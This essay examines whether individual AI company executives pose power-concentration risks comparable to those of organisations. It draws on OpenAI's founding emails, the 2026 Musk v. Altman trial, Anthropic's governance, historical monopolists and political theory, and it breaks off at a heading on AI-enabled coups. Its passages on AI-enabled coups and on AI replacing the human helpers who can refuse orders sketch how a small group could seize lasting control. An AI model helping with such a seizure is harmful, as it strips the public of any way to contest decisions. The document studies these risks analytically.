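# Do individual executives pose power-concentration risks comparable to those of organisations?

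## What the question asks

Power concentration is a state in which a few people can make decisions that bind many others, who have no effective way to refuse, reverse or punish those decisions. Advanced AI could bring it about. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how much language models help users who seek to shift power, reports that a United Nations advisory body lists power concentration among the risks of AI, and that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, forbids its models to help with illegitimate forms of it. Most writing on the risk deals with organisations, meaning companies, agencies and states considered apart from whoever leads them. Executives, the people who run the companies, get less attention, and whether they should get more is disputed.

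Suppose a company has finished training a model far more capable than anything on the market. Its safety staff want two more months of testing, but a competitor is about to release something similar and a large investor is waiting for revenue. The company releases the model, and newspapers report that "the company" decided to. The chief executive may have made the choice alone, over the staff's objections, or may have wanted to wait but given in to the investor. Or perhaps nobody made much of a decision, because the release date had been in a plan for a year.

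How to make the next release go better depends on which of these happened. If the chief executive overrode everyone, a board able to stop a release would help, and a different chief executive might too. If the release happened because of the investor's money, a new chief executive would change little. The question is also about who weighs the harm. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told Politico in October 2026 that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". A Los Angeles Times column, *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), asks whether it is safe to leave that judgement to people in his position. The New Republic's *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?* reports his reasoning that giving everyone access to powerful models will do far more good than bad.

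### Formal and practical control

A check is any person, body or rule able to stop, reverse or punish a leader's decision. In the example above, the board, the safety staff, the investor and a regulator are all possible checks, but only those that could really have delayed the release count. Both formal and practical control matter here. Formal control is the legal right to decide, appoint or remove, as set out in charters, share terms and statutes. Practical control is the ability to get one's way, whatever those documents say.

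The sociologist Max Weber drew a similar distinction a century ago. As *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) restates him, Weber defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, and he distinguished the probability that people will obey a command from the formal right to give it. Because probabilities come in degrees, an executive can, for example, have near-total practical control over hiring but little over a budget that depends on outside money.

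In November 2023, the people with formal control of OpenAI turned out not to have practical control. The board of its nonprofit parent, which formally controlled the commercial company, dismissed Altman on a Friday. By Tuesday night, after most of the staff had protested, he was on his way back and most of the directors were out, as *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* recounts. Microsoft had committed at least $13 billion to OpenAI, and Fortune (2023) argued that this dependence gave Microsoft a control that no governance document mentioned. It is still arguable who held practical control that week, because Altman needed the support of employees and an investor to get his job back, and they could have withheld it.

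### The person, the office and the organisation

One way to separate the risk a leader poses from the risk the organisation poses is to ask what would change if someone else took over. If a competent outsider became chief executive and every important decision stayed the same, the risk lies in the organisation or the market around it. If the decisions changed but the newcomer could make them just as freely, that freedom comes with the office. But some power leaves with the person, such as shares with extra votes, the loyalty of senior staff, a reputation among investors or a private fortune.

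Anthropic separates the chief executive's office from the founders' voting power. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, and its share offering is set to make it the most valuable such company, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Its seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through special stock. Once most of them have left and that stock is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. An outsider who succeeded Dario Amodei, the chief executive and one of the seven, would inherit his office but not his part in the founders' votes.

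The replacement test has limits. Nobody can run the same company twice with different leaders, so every answer is partly a guess about who the successor would have been. A change of leader can also improve conduct without fixing the underlying problem, since a considerate executive may hand the same unchecked office to somebody worse.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) distinguishes larger pools of capital from more concentrated decision-making over them, for example when owners delegate more to one decisive executive. Either can happen without the other. A company might grow tenfold under a vigilant board, or stay the same size while its directors stop objecting to the chief executive's decisions.

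### Scale, added risk and scrutiny

The question of whether executives pose risks "comparable" to those of organisations contains several questions, and the evidence does not support the same answer to all of them.

The question is partly whether a single executive can do as much harm as a company or a state. Acting alone, an executive has roughly the means of any other rich person. Nearly all the capacity for large harm comes from the organisation's models, data centres, staff and money, so the risk depends on how much of that capacity one person can direct before a check stops them. Someone with complete control of a company has, by definition, the company's capacity for harm. To match a state, the executive's company would have to become more powerful than governments, or the executive would have to take part in capturing one. The second possibility is the fear behind the term AI-enabled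 coup (an illegitimate seizure of power by one person or a small group, made possible by advanced AI).

Added risk is the expected harm under this executive minus the expected harm under whoever would plausibly have had the job instead. An executive may control enormous resources yet add no risk, because any successor would use them in the same way. Added risk can also be negative, as when a cautious executive holds back a model that every other candidate would have released. AI executives seem to judge one another in something like these terms. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, draws on a book by the journalist Kevin Roose to describe the rivalry between Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its competitor xAI. On this account, each thinks the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI and sincerely believes that the world would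 do best if his own company won, though at most one of them can be right.

A further practical question is whether scrutiny should apply to the person. Person-level scrutiny means vetting, duties or liability for a named individual, while organisation-level scrutiny means audits, disclosures or duties for a company or agency. The answer does not follow directly from how much risk the individual adds. If an executive is dangerous mainly because the board is weak, a stronger board may be the better remedy. A legislature might also make executives personally liable even if they were all interchangeable, on the grounds that shareholders pay a company's fines and executives pay their own. Journalists already scrutinise individuals informally. In the Lawfare podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss the 16,000-word New Yorker profile whose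 title raises the question of whether Altman can be trusted. A profile can inform the people who have power over an executive, but it cannot oblige the executive to do anything.

### Who holds which view

Much of the research literature does not treat individuals as a separate category. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts power concentration into corporate and state forms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgements of 272 experts, defines the risk in terms of "entities or groups" that own or have access to powerful AI. Individuals tend to appear only as the most extreme case, as in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which describes how almost all global power could end up with one country, one company "or even just one person".

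Natalia Renta of Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group, makes the most direct case for looking at individuals. In *Who Will Control AI?*, Renta (2025) argues that a few individuals, as well as a few companies, may control the technology's future. She focuses on corporate law and hardly discusses anyone's character. Delaware, long the usual legal home of American companies, changed its rules in 2025 in ways that, by her account, make it easier for insiders to escape scrutiny when they deal with their own company. Texas let companies bar lawsuits by shareholders who own too little stock. If she describes these changes correctly, they weaken checks on insiders, but they don't show that insiders have abused their power. Another of her examples, a 2024 Delaware law, gave large early investors rights that can amount to control of the board, but an investor with such rights may restrain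 a chief executive as easily as protect one.

In *Extreme power concentration*, published in 2025 by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar worries about power concentrating in any small group, whether of company leaders, officials or both. In her invented scenario, an American company's executives sit with government officials on a council that oversees AI. The executives' systems draft the proposals and filter what the other members see, until the executives have power without needing to seize it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she describes a similar outcome for a whole country, in which people still vote but a handful of oligarchs make the important decisions. On this view, a lone executive matters as the smallest possible group. She also gives reasons for doubt. Competition may keep AI capabilities spread out, and stricter government oversight of companies could make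 it easier for officials to grab power.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, gives a stricter definition. AI must enable a single actor or small group to acquire power, that power must severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. No executive today comes close to meeting all three conditions, so the concern is about where present trends could lead.

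Other writers think the attention to individuals is a mistake. Hao (2026), in *The Elon Musk v Sam Altman Battle Is a Distraction*, argues that if OpenAI lost its lead, a "barely distinguishable competitor" would take its place and behave in much the same way. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT's Head Honcho* (2026) likewise expects the industry to demand scale and speed whoever leads it. The New Republic argues that whether chief executives are good people makes no difference, since only law and its enforcement will protect the public from them. *Better founders won't fix Silicon Valley* gives the example of Google's founders, who wrote as young researchers that advertising would compromise a search engine, then adopted it and relaxed their own limits on it as the company grew. The article grants that the quirks of particular executives contribute to particular harmful acts.

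That concession is significant. Commercial pressure explains well why rival companies all build bigger models and look for revenue, but it explains less about a single decision taken in a week, which is the kind an unusual person could most easily change. The structural argument also depends on a mechanism, which in the Google example is shareholders who insist on growth. Renta describes laws that weaken shareholders' control over insiders. To the extent that she is right, executives have less need to do what investors want, although a company that needs billions in new capital each year will still have to satisfy whoever provides it.

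Cowen would rather see the leading companies finish roughly level, so that competition restrains all of them. Musk and Altman had a similar idea when they founded OpenAI. In a 2025 deposition, quoted in Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too* (2026), Musk said he had come to fear a world in which "any one person would control AI". He meant Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Musk was suing Altman by then and had an interest in giving this account, but emails from 2015 in the same case also show him contrasting the new venture with DeepMind. He and Altman responded to one powerful executive by creating a rival organisation, where another executive later became powerful.

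### How authority runs through an AI company

In an ordinary company the shareholders elect a board of directors, normally with one vote per share. The board appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the largest decisions. The chief executive runs the business and chooses the senior staff. Employees have little formal control, but they can object, resign together or take what they know to the authorities. Regulators and courts can act only where the law gives them the power. AI companies depart from this pattern in several ways. Some founders hold dual-class shares, which give them more votes than other owners and let them choose the directors who are supposed to supervise them. At Anthropic an independent trust elects and removes a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario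 Amodei. It would have to work through the directors, who would have to agree.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Historical cases show what leaders with few checks have done, over periods long enough for the consequences to appear. They don't reliably show how often such leaders do harm, because historians write more about tyrants and tycoons than about unremarkable people who held the same power, and because none of these leaders had advanced AI. Theory can address situations without precedent, such as how a leader's need for cooperation changes when machines do the work, but its conclusions depend on many successive steps. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. The same applies to the path from an ambitious executive to lasting power concentration.

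Company filings are the best source on formal control. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which summarises Anthropic's prospectus, each continuing founder casts one vote on how to use the founders' joint block. The prospectus doesn't show whether the other six usually follow Amodei.

Statistical studies of leaders come closest to the replacement test because they compare many organisations before and after a change of leader. But they yield averages, mostly for outcomes such as profit or growth, and there are too few leading AI developers to study this way. Experiments can isolate the effect of power on behaviour because researchers assign power at random, but that power is usually small and lasts about as long as the session.

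Case records show who prevailed when somebody tried to stop an executive, but they over-represent spectacular conflicts and miss any check so strong that no executive ever tests it. Testimony adds what insiders saw, though insiders have reasons to slant their accounts. Musk alleged that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed the company's charitable mission; they denied breaking any agreement with him. The trial ended on procedural grounds in May 2026, as Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) reports, leaving a large public record but no ruling on who was telling the truth. Surveys reach more people but depend on how well respondents know themselves, and someone who feels constrained by rules may still be the person everyone else defers to. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025) used questionnaires to study the personal power of leaders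 in AI institutions, and offers its results as preliminary, with hypotheses for others to test.

Statutes and regulations establish whom an authority may question, fine or bar from a post. Enforcement records may show how often it does so and whether executives behave differently as a result.

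## Concern about powerful business leaders before modern AI

Americans had been arguing about the power of individual businessmen for well over a century when Musk and Altman founded OpenAI, partly out of fear of one rival executive.

### Monopolists and bankers

In the 1880s the owners of competing American companies began handing their shares to common trustees, who ran whole industries as single businesses. John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil was the best known of these "trusts". In 1890 Senator John Sherman of Ohio proposed a law against them and compared the men in charge to monarchs. He said that people who would refuse an emperor "should not submit to an autocrat of trade" (reprinted by the history site Brewminate). The comparison holds even if a trust keeps prices low, because the public still has no way to remove the men who run it, just as subjects have no way to remove a king who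 rules well.

Sherman's law did little at first. American Heritage counts only eighteen cases in the law's first ten years. In one of them the government tried to stop the American Sugar Refining Company, which had more than 70% of the sugar business, from merging with six companies that had another 17%. The Supreme Court decided in 1895 that manufacturing was not in itself commerce, which put the sugar monopoly beyond the law's reach.

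By 1912 attention had moved to the bankers who financed the big companies. The Pujo Committee (1912), a House of Representatives inquiry under Arsène Pujo of Louisiana, investigated whether a few New York financiers controlled the country's credit. Its count of board seats, which the lawyer Louis Brandeis reprinted in *Other People's Money*, showed that partners and directors of a handful of allied banks, with J. P. Morgan & Co. at their centre, held 341 directorships in 112 corporations. Those corporations had combined resources or capitalisation of $22.245 billion, when the entire American economy produced a little under $40 billion a year. Transport companies, mostly railroads, accounted for 105 of the seats and more than half of the $22.245 billion.

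These figures can easily be taken to show more power than the bankers had. The $22 billion belonged to the companies and their investors. The bankers held an average of three seats per company, too few to outvote the rest of a large board, and the seats were split among more than one man.

Morgan testified in December 1912, aged 75. The committee's counsel, Samuel Untermyer, asked him whether commercial credit was based primarily on money or property. "No, sir; the first thing is character," Morgan replied. He said he had given a man a cheque for a million dollars knowing that the man did not have a cent. Morgan presumably meant this as a defence of bankers, but it also gave the committee a reason to care who the banker was, because someone he disliked might have trouble getting a large loan. He denied, however, having the power his board seats suggested. In testimony reproduced in the pamphlet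 *The Justification of Wall Street*, he said he did not believe he could carry any question through any board against the views of the other directors.

The Pujo Committee's *Report of the Committee Appointed Pursuant to House Resolutions 429 and 504* (1913) concluded that control of money and credit was passing to a few leaders of finance. Brandeis wrote in the opening chapter of *Other People's Money* that the investment banker was the "dominant element" in an American oligarchy, and that banks and insurance companies were his tools.

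Congress responded in 1914 with the Clayton Act. DocsTeach, the teaching site of the US National Archives, traces the Act's ban on interlocking directorships to Pujo's inquiry. Section 8 of the Act forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competing companies above a certain size. Nobody has to prove that the director did anything wrong, and the usual remedy is for the director to resign from one of the boards. This scrutiny of individuals is more than a hundred years old, but it is narrow. A banker could still sit on the boards of a railroad and of the steelmaker that sold it rails, because the two did not compete. Section 8 also puts no limit on how much power a person may have inside one company.

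### Who holds the positions and who wins the arguments

*The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), by the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means, studied power inside companies by working out who could in practice choose the board of each of the 200 largest American non-financial companies. In 44% of them, which held 58% of the group's wealth, no shareholder owned enough to do so. The managers controlled the process by which scattered shareholders voted, so in effect they chose the directors who were supposed to supervise them. In another 21%, someone controlled the company without owning most of it, through a legal device such as shares with extra votes. Founders who control their companies through dual-class shares today fit this category.

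Berle and Means showed that control could exist without ownership. They did not show that it mattered which manager had it.

The sociologist C. Wright Mills thought the powerful could be identified by their positions alone. In *The Power Elite* (1956), he argued that a small circle of people at the top of corporations, the military and the federal government held posts that allowed their occupants to make decisions of national consequence. He considered holding these posts more important than actually making such decisions, because even a failure to act had large effects.

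The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that this confused the potential for control with control. He argued in "A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model" (1958) that to show a ruling elite exists, researchers must define the group precisely, find a fair sample of important decisions on which its wishes ran against those of other groups, and show that it regularly got its way. He then studied decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, and reported in *Who Governs?* (1961) that mostly different people prevailed in each area.

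Morgan had made Dahl's argument about half a century earlier. When Pujo's staff counted the seats he and his associates held, he replied that he could not have won a vote against the other directors. But in 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out a serious weakness in Dahl's test, which is that powerful people can keep a dispute from reaching a decision. An executive who picked his own directors may never face a vote. If so, a researcher who counts only open conflicts will find very little power in the companies where one person has the most. Counting positions has the opposite fault, since it credits people with power they may be unable to use.

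### Machines as instruments of control

Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar, had imagined a machine that could govern a country. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that such machines were helpless by themselves. He saw a danger that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use them to increase their control over everybody else. His argument does not require machines to have aims of their own, and he did not single out businessmen.

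The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered much more capable machines in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. One project might get far enough ahead in AI that it could take over the world and create a singleton. Much of the book is about whether a superintelligent machine would do what its makers wanted. Even if it did, somebody would have to decide what to tell it. Musk publicly recommended the book in August 2014, less than a year before he and Altman began to plan a laboratory.

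### The struggle over OpenAI

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial in 2026, Musk traced his own decision to conversations with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he thought was not alarmed enough about the risks, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). By February 2016 Musk had another complaint and was writing of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Wanting to rule is a different fault from carelessness, and the emails contain much more assertion than evidence that Google's leaders wanted to rule.

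The founders' first remedy was a plan Altman proposed in June 2015. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the internet billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to everything. The plan would itself have concentrated power, because these five would have decided for the world and nobody could have overruled them. It went no further, and when the founders drafted the public announcement in December, Altman wrote that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few".

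Two years later the founders concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing, which a charity was unlikely to raise, and began negotiating over a commercial company. OpenAI (2024) published much of the correspondence to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, so the selection favours the company, but the emails are long and Musk has not disowned them. Musk wanted more than half of the shares and the post of chief executive. In an email of September 2017 he proposed to appoint four directors, against three for the other founders, so that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". He added that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people. On a board of sixteen, his four appointees would hold a quarter of the votes.

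Under Musk's proposal, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block a newcomer. Once he had filled his four seats, the board could have grown enough to end his majority only with his appointees' consent. He may well have meant to allow this, and he wrote in the same email that he should probably lose if everyone else on the board opposed him. But the others would have had to rely on him to do so.

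Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the co-founders who ran the technical work, made much the same objection a week later. They told Musk by email that the proposed terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks). They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create one, so they thought it made no sense to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They did not accuse him of planning it. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power over him. They disagreed, because the company would matter far more than any employee who might leave once it was close to AGI.

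In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they could not fully trust Altman's judgement because they did not understand what he was trying to achieve, and they asked why the title of chief executive was so important to him. These doubts differed in kind from those about Musk, although Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* treats them as similar. Brockman and Sutskever questioned Altman's motives, whereas their complaint about Musk was about specific terms that would have given him control. Altman told Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between with Musk, that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever.

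The writers admitted that they had nearly stopped contesting Musk's control because they expected their own shares to make them rich within a few years. They wrote that Altman had held firm when they were ready to give in.

Musk answered within minutes that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. According to OpenAI, he had already withheld money during the talks, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries. Musk left the board in February 2018 after unsuccessfully proposing that OpenAI join his car company, Tesla. This is close to the kind of case Dahl wanted, with a named person, a recorded wish and opponents who had something to lose. Musk had the most money but lost because the others had skills he could not easily replace and preferred no deal to his terms.

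OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, promised to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power" and said the organisation's main duty was to humanity. It set no limit on how much control one person could have over OpenAI, though that had been the subject of the quarrel a few months before. Altman became chief executive the following year, and in 2023 the board dismissed him and then had to take him back.

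### What the 2026 trial decided

Musk sued in 2024, and the case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk, who had given the charity $38 million, alleged that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at its expense. They denied it, and OpenAI said he was trying to damage a competitor to xAI. Musk asked for up to $150 billion to go to OpenAI's nonprofit and for the court to remove both men from their posts (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). By seeking their removal, Musk treated it as important who ran the company.

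ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that each side in the trial accused the other of wanting control. Musk's lawyer told the jury that the defendants had "made themselves more powerful", and warned of the danger of a small group controlling a superpowerful AI. Altman testified that Musk had at first wanted 90% of the shares. Altman also said that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk replied that maybe it should pass to his children. This testimony, reported in KTVU's *Live updates*, is one rival's recollection of a conversation nine years earlier.

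Musk admitted he had sought control at the start. "If I'm providing almost all the money," he said, initial control "would make sense", and later investors would have diluted it. Bloomberg Tax's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* (2026) also reports his view of the 2017 email, which he read aloud to the jury. He thought his co-founders had gone back on an agreement and were being disingenuous, because they really wanted as many shares as possible for themselves. Their own admission about money gives his view some support.

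On 18 May the nine jurors found unanimously, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been prepared "to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). The jurors concluded that any harm to Musk came before the cut-off dates, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim (IBTimes Australia, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*).

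Following the instructions on the verdict form, the jurors stopped after answering the questions about timing, so they did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust or enriched themselves unjustly. They also did not reach the claim that Microsoft had helped, or OpenAI's argument that Musk had forfeited his case by trying to hire away its staff, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains. The form had no question about whether either man had sought too much power. Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026). By August he had not filed a notice of appeal, claims under competition law and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, and a mediator was trying to settle the whole dispute, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (roughly, "AI's lawsuit of the century, to be continued"), a Chinese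 legal analysis.

The documents from the case prove that people inside a leading AI company feared control by one executive as early as 2017, five years before ChatGPT. They provide much less evidence about whether the fear was justified, and nearly everyone who voiced it had a competing interest. Musk warned about Hassabis while starting a competitor to DeepMind, and Altman opposed Musk's control while wanting to be chief executive himself.

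### Rockefeller, Morgan and Ford beside today's leaders

People have worried about powerful business leaders for 130 years, but that does not show the worries were justified. Some of the old warnings hold up well. In 1911 the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil after finding that it had unlawfully excluded competitors. Other warnings are harder to judge. Investors may have gained from having a Morgan partner on a company's board, because he could monitor its managers and they could not. What OpenAI's founders feared from Google in 2015 has not happened, because DeepMind has several strong competitors, including OpenAI. The founders may have exaggerated the danger, or they may have helped prevent it by starting OpenAI.

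Michelotti (2025), in *Concentration of Power in the Broligarch Era*, argues that today's technology leaders have more reach than powerful industrialists such as Rockefeller, Morgan and Henry Ford did. The platforms of Meta, Alphabet and X serve billions of people in many countries, she writes, and a few founders decide what those people may see and say. Their votes protect them from other shareholders. The Ford family still has similar protection, with about 40% of the votes in Ford for less than 2% of the stock.

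The industrialists, however, had more control over their markets than any AI developer has. At its height Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil. U.S. Steel, which Morgan put together in 1901, began with roughly two-thirds of the country's steel output, and in the early 1920s Ford made about half of the country's cars. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI sell similar products, and customers can switch between them. According to Mondaq, Gonzalez Rogers doubted Musk's remaining claims in June 2026 partly because of what she called "fierce competition" in AI, though she asked for fuller arguments before ruling. OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion is less than 3% of a year's American output. The companies on Pujo's list had assets worth more than half of a year's output at the time, although the bankers only partly controlled them.

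Governments were also weaker then. The United States had no central bank until 1913, and during the panic of 1907 Morgan gathered the other bankers and decided which institutions to rescue.

Henry Ford is the best example of harm that depended on the individual. From 1919 he and his family owned the whole company, so no outside shareholder could object to what he did with it. In 1920 his newspaper, the *Dearborn Independent*, began a long campaign against Jews, and his car dealers had to distribute the paper. Competition did not push Ford into this, and another head of the company would probably not have done the same. Rockefeller's monopoly is a less clear example, since several of his rivals would gladly have built one.

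Current market shares may also be a poor guide to AI's future. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified for Musk's side at $5,000 an hour, told the court that the first company to build AGI would have a very big advantage and a growing lead. If he is right, today's competition could disappear within a few years. Market share also doesn't measure harm to people who are not customers. An executive whose company has only a tenth of the market can still harm people who have never used a chatbot, for example by releasing a model that helps criminals break into hospitals.

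## Why leaders have needed other people, and what AI could change

An executive who wanted to release a dangerous model could not do it alone. Engineers would have to finish the model and put it on servers, and any of them could refuse, resign or call a journalist. Political theorists have argued for centuries that rulers of every kind depend on helpers. If they are right, AI that can do the helpers' work would remove a check that nobody has had to write into a charter or constitution.

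### Helpers who can refuse

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1552, the French writer Étienne de la Boétie asked why whole nations put up with a tyrant who has no power except what they give him. He thought four or five people keep the country obedient, because they have the ruler's ear and share his plunder. Six hundred more profit under them, and under the six hundred are six thousand who run provinces and handle money, so a large part of the country has some reason to want the tyrant to stay. He thought guards and weapons explained very little of this obedience.

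The numbers are rhetorical, but the arrangement is weak near the top, where a few people know the ruler's plans and can get close to him. De la Boétie pointed out that guards had killed more Roman emperors than they had saved.

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that only opinion keeps governors in place, since the governed could always overpower them. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to persuade his Mamluks, the soldiers who enforced his rule. Hume mainly meant the opinions that the government is useful and that the ruler has a right to rule. He treated fear and the hope of reward as secondary. One man's own strength doesn't reach far, so a tyrant can frighten people only if they already think that others will obey him.

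Hume's account helps explain why authority can collapse quickly. An employee who expects colleagues to comply will usually comply too, but one who expects them to walk out may join them, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI in 2023.

Neither writer showed that helpers refuse often. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work, observes that even totalitarian states need human agents to staff their security services. The totalitarian states of the twentieth century recruited plenty of them. Helpers are a check only when they object to an order and can bear the consequences of disobeying it.

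### What support costs a leader

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out a mathematical model of this dependence, known as selectorate theory. The selectorate is everybody with an institutional say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or the senior officers in a military regime. The winning coalition is the smallest group of them whose support the leader needs to stay in power. S is the size of the selectorate, and W is the size of the winning coalition.

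Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as contracts and bribes, or with public goods that everybody enjoys, such as security and the rule of law. Suppose a leader has $1,000, which would pay for a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. With a coalition of 10, she can instead give each supporter $100, and they will prefer the cash. With a coalition of 100, she has only $10 for each, so they will prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the cash and the public good are worth the same to each of them. With 100 supporters, she provides the public good because bribing that many people is too expensive, not because she is kinder.

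The model also explains why supporters stay loyal when a rival offers them more. In each round the leader makes her coalition an offer and keeps whatever she doesn't spend, and a challenger makes a competing offer. Supporters know that the current leader favours them, but nobody knows whom the challenger will favour once he is in office. A supporter who defects therefore has only a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition. If the coalition is 10 people out of a selectorate of 1,000, that chance is 1%, so the challenger has to offer a great deal immediately. If the selectorate is only 20, the chance is 50%, and the leader has to give her supporters more to keep them loyal.

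Political scientists have argued about the evidence for the theory. Its authors accepted in 2008 that they had mishandled control variables in some of their statistical tests, but still maintained that coalition size predicts what governments provide.

If the theory is applied to a company, the chief executive's selectorate is the directors or, less directly, the shareholders who elect them. Most employees are in neither group, although the executive needs their work. Leaders therefore depend on other people for both votes and labour, and AI would mostly replace the labour. Five directors could still dismiss a chief executive who had a million AI workers, as long as the AI workers, the security guards and the courts accepted the dismissal.

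Losing the need for labour can still change how leaders treat everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, work and soldiers. A government that lives on oil revenue can use it to keep the army and the rich loyal, and give less attention to the public. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, extended the selectorate model to cover revolutions and found a similar pattern. Governments whose revenue depended little on their citizens' work tended to answer unrest by restricting freedoms such as assembly, while others tended to offer more public goods. Oil is an imperfect comparison because people still have to guard the wells, whereas AI could replace the guards too.

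*The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) adds a complication to the original model, in which supporters feel sure of their place under the current leader. If they are as unsure of their place under her as under the challenger, she has to offer them at least as much as the challenger does. Staff who expect AI to take their jobs next year are in that position. They may be least loyal just before the executive can do without them, and a company partway through automating its research could have more leaks and resignations than one that has not begun.

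### Why organisations drift towards rule by a few

The many people leaders depend on usually do not end up in charge. The sociologist Robert Michels explained why in *Oligarchy*, which reprints parts of his 1911 book *Political Parties*. He studied socialist parties and trade unions because they were formally democratic and committed to equality, which made rule by a few harder to explain there than in an army.

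The process he described begins with practical problems. Ten thousand members cannot meet in one hall to settle every dispute, so they elect delegates. At first they control these delegates closely. Early leagues of Italian farm workers elected their chief by a four-fifths majority, and he could not negotiate over wages without a written authority signed by every member. Some English unions chose delegates by lot. As the work grew to include law, accounts and bargaining, it needed trained people, and the German socialists opened a school for officials in Berlin in 1906. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 were already experienced officials, 49 got posts as soon as they finished, and 40 went back to manual work.

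Officials like these know things the members do not, and they decide what the members hear. They also control promotion and can absorb rivals. When a movement of young socialists appeared, the party and union leaders created a committee to guide it and gave themselves eight of the twelve seats. Michels summed up his law as "Who says organization, says oligarchy." He accepted that members could replace a leader, but thought this generally happened when another leader had stirred them up.

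Calling Michels's claim about oligarchy a law goes too far. The organisation scholar Thomas Diefenbach objected in 2019 that no evidence could refute it, since any democratic organisation might still turn into an oligarchy later. TSElosophers (2020), a University of Turku reading group, thought his article reduced the law to a threat that organisations can guard against, and added that larger organisations are more prone to oligarchy. Christiaens argues in *Plebeian cooperativism* that critics of worker-owned companies misread both Michels and the research on how such companies are run.

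AI companies are not democracies, so their leaders have less power to gain. Michels is more useful here for his view that leaders became powerful mainly because the organisation could not manage without their expertise. In an AI company, many of the indispensable experts are researchers, which gives them some protection from the chief executive. If AI supplied that expertise, directors and junior staff could use it to understand decisions that only specialists follow today, but an executive could also use it to replace the specialists. The outcome would depend largely on who had access to the best systems.

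Michels also described rule by a few people, who can quarrel with each other. This is why favourites killed the tyrants de la Boétie described. To rule alone, a leader must be able to do without favourites too.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

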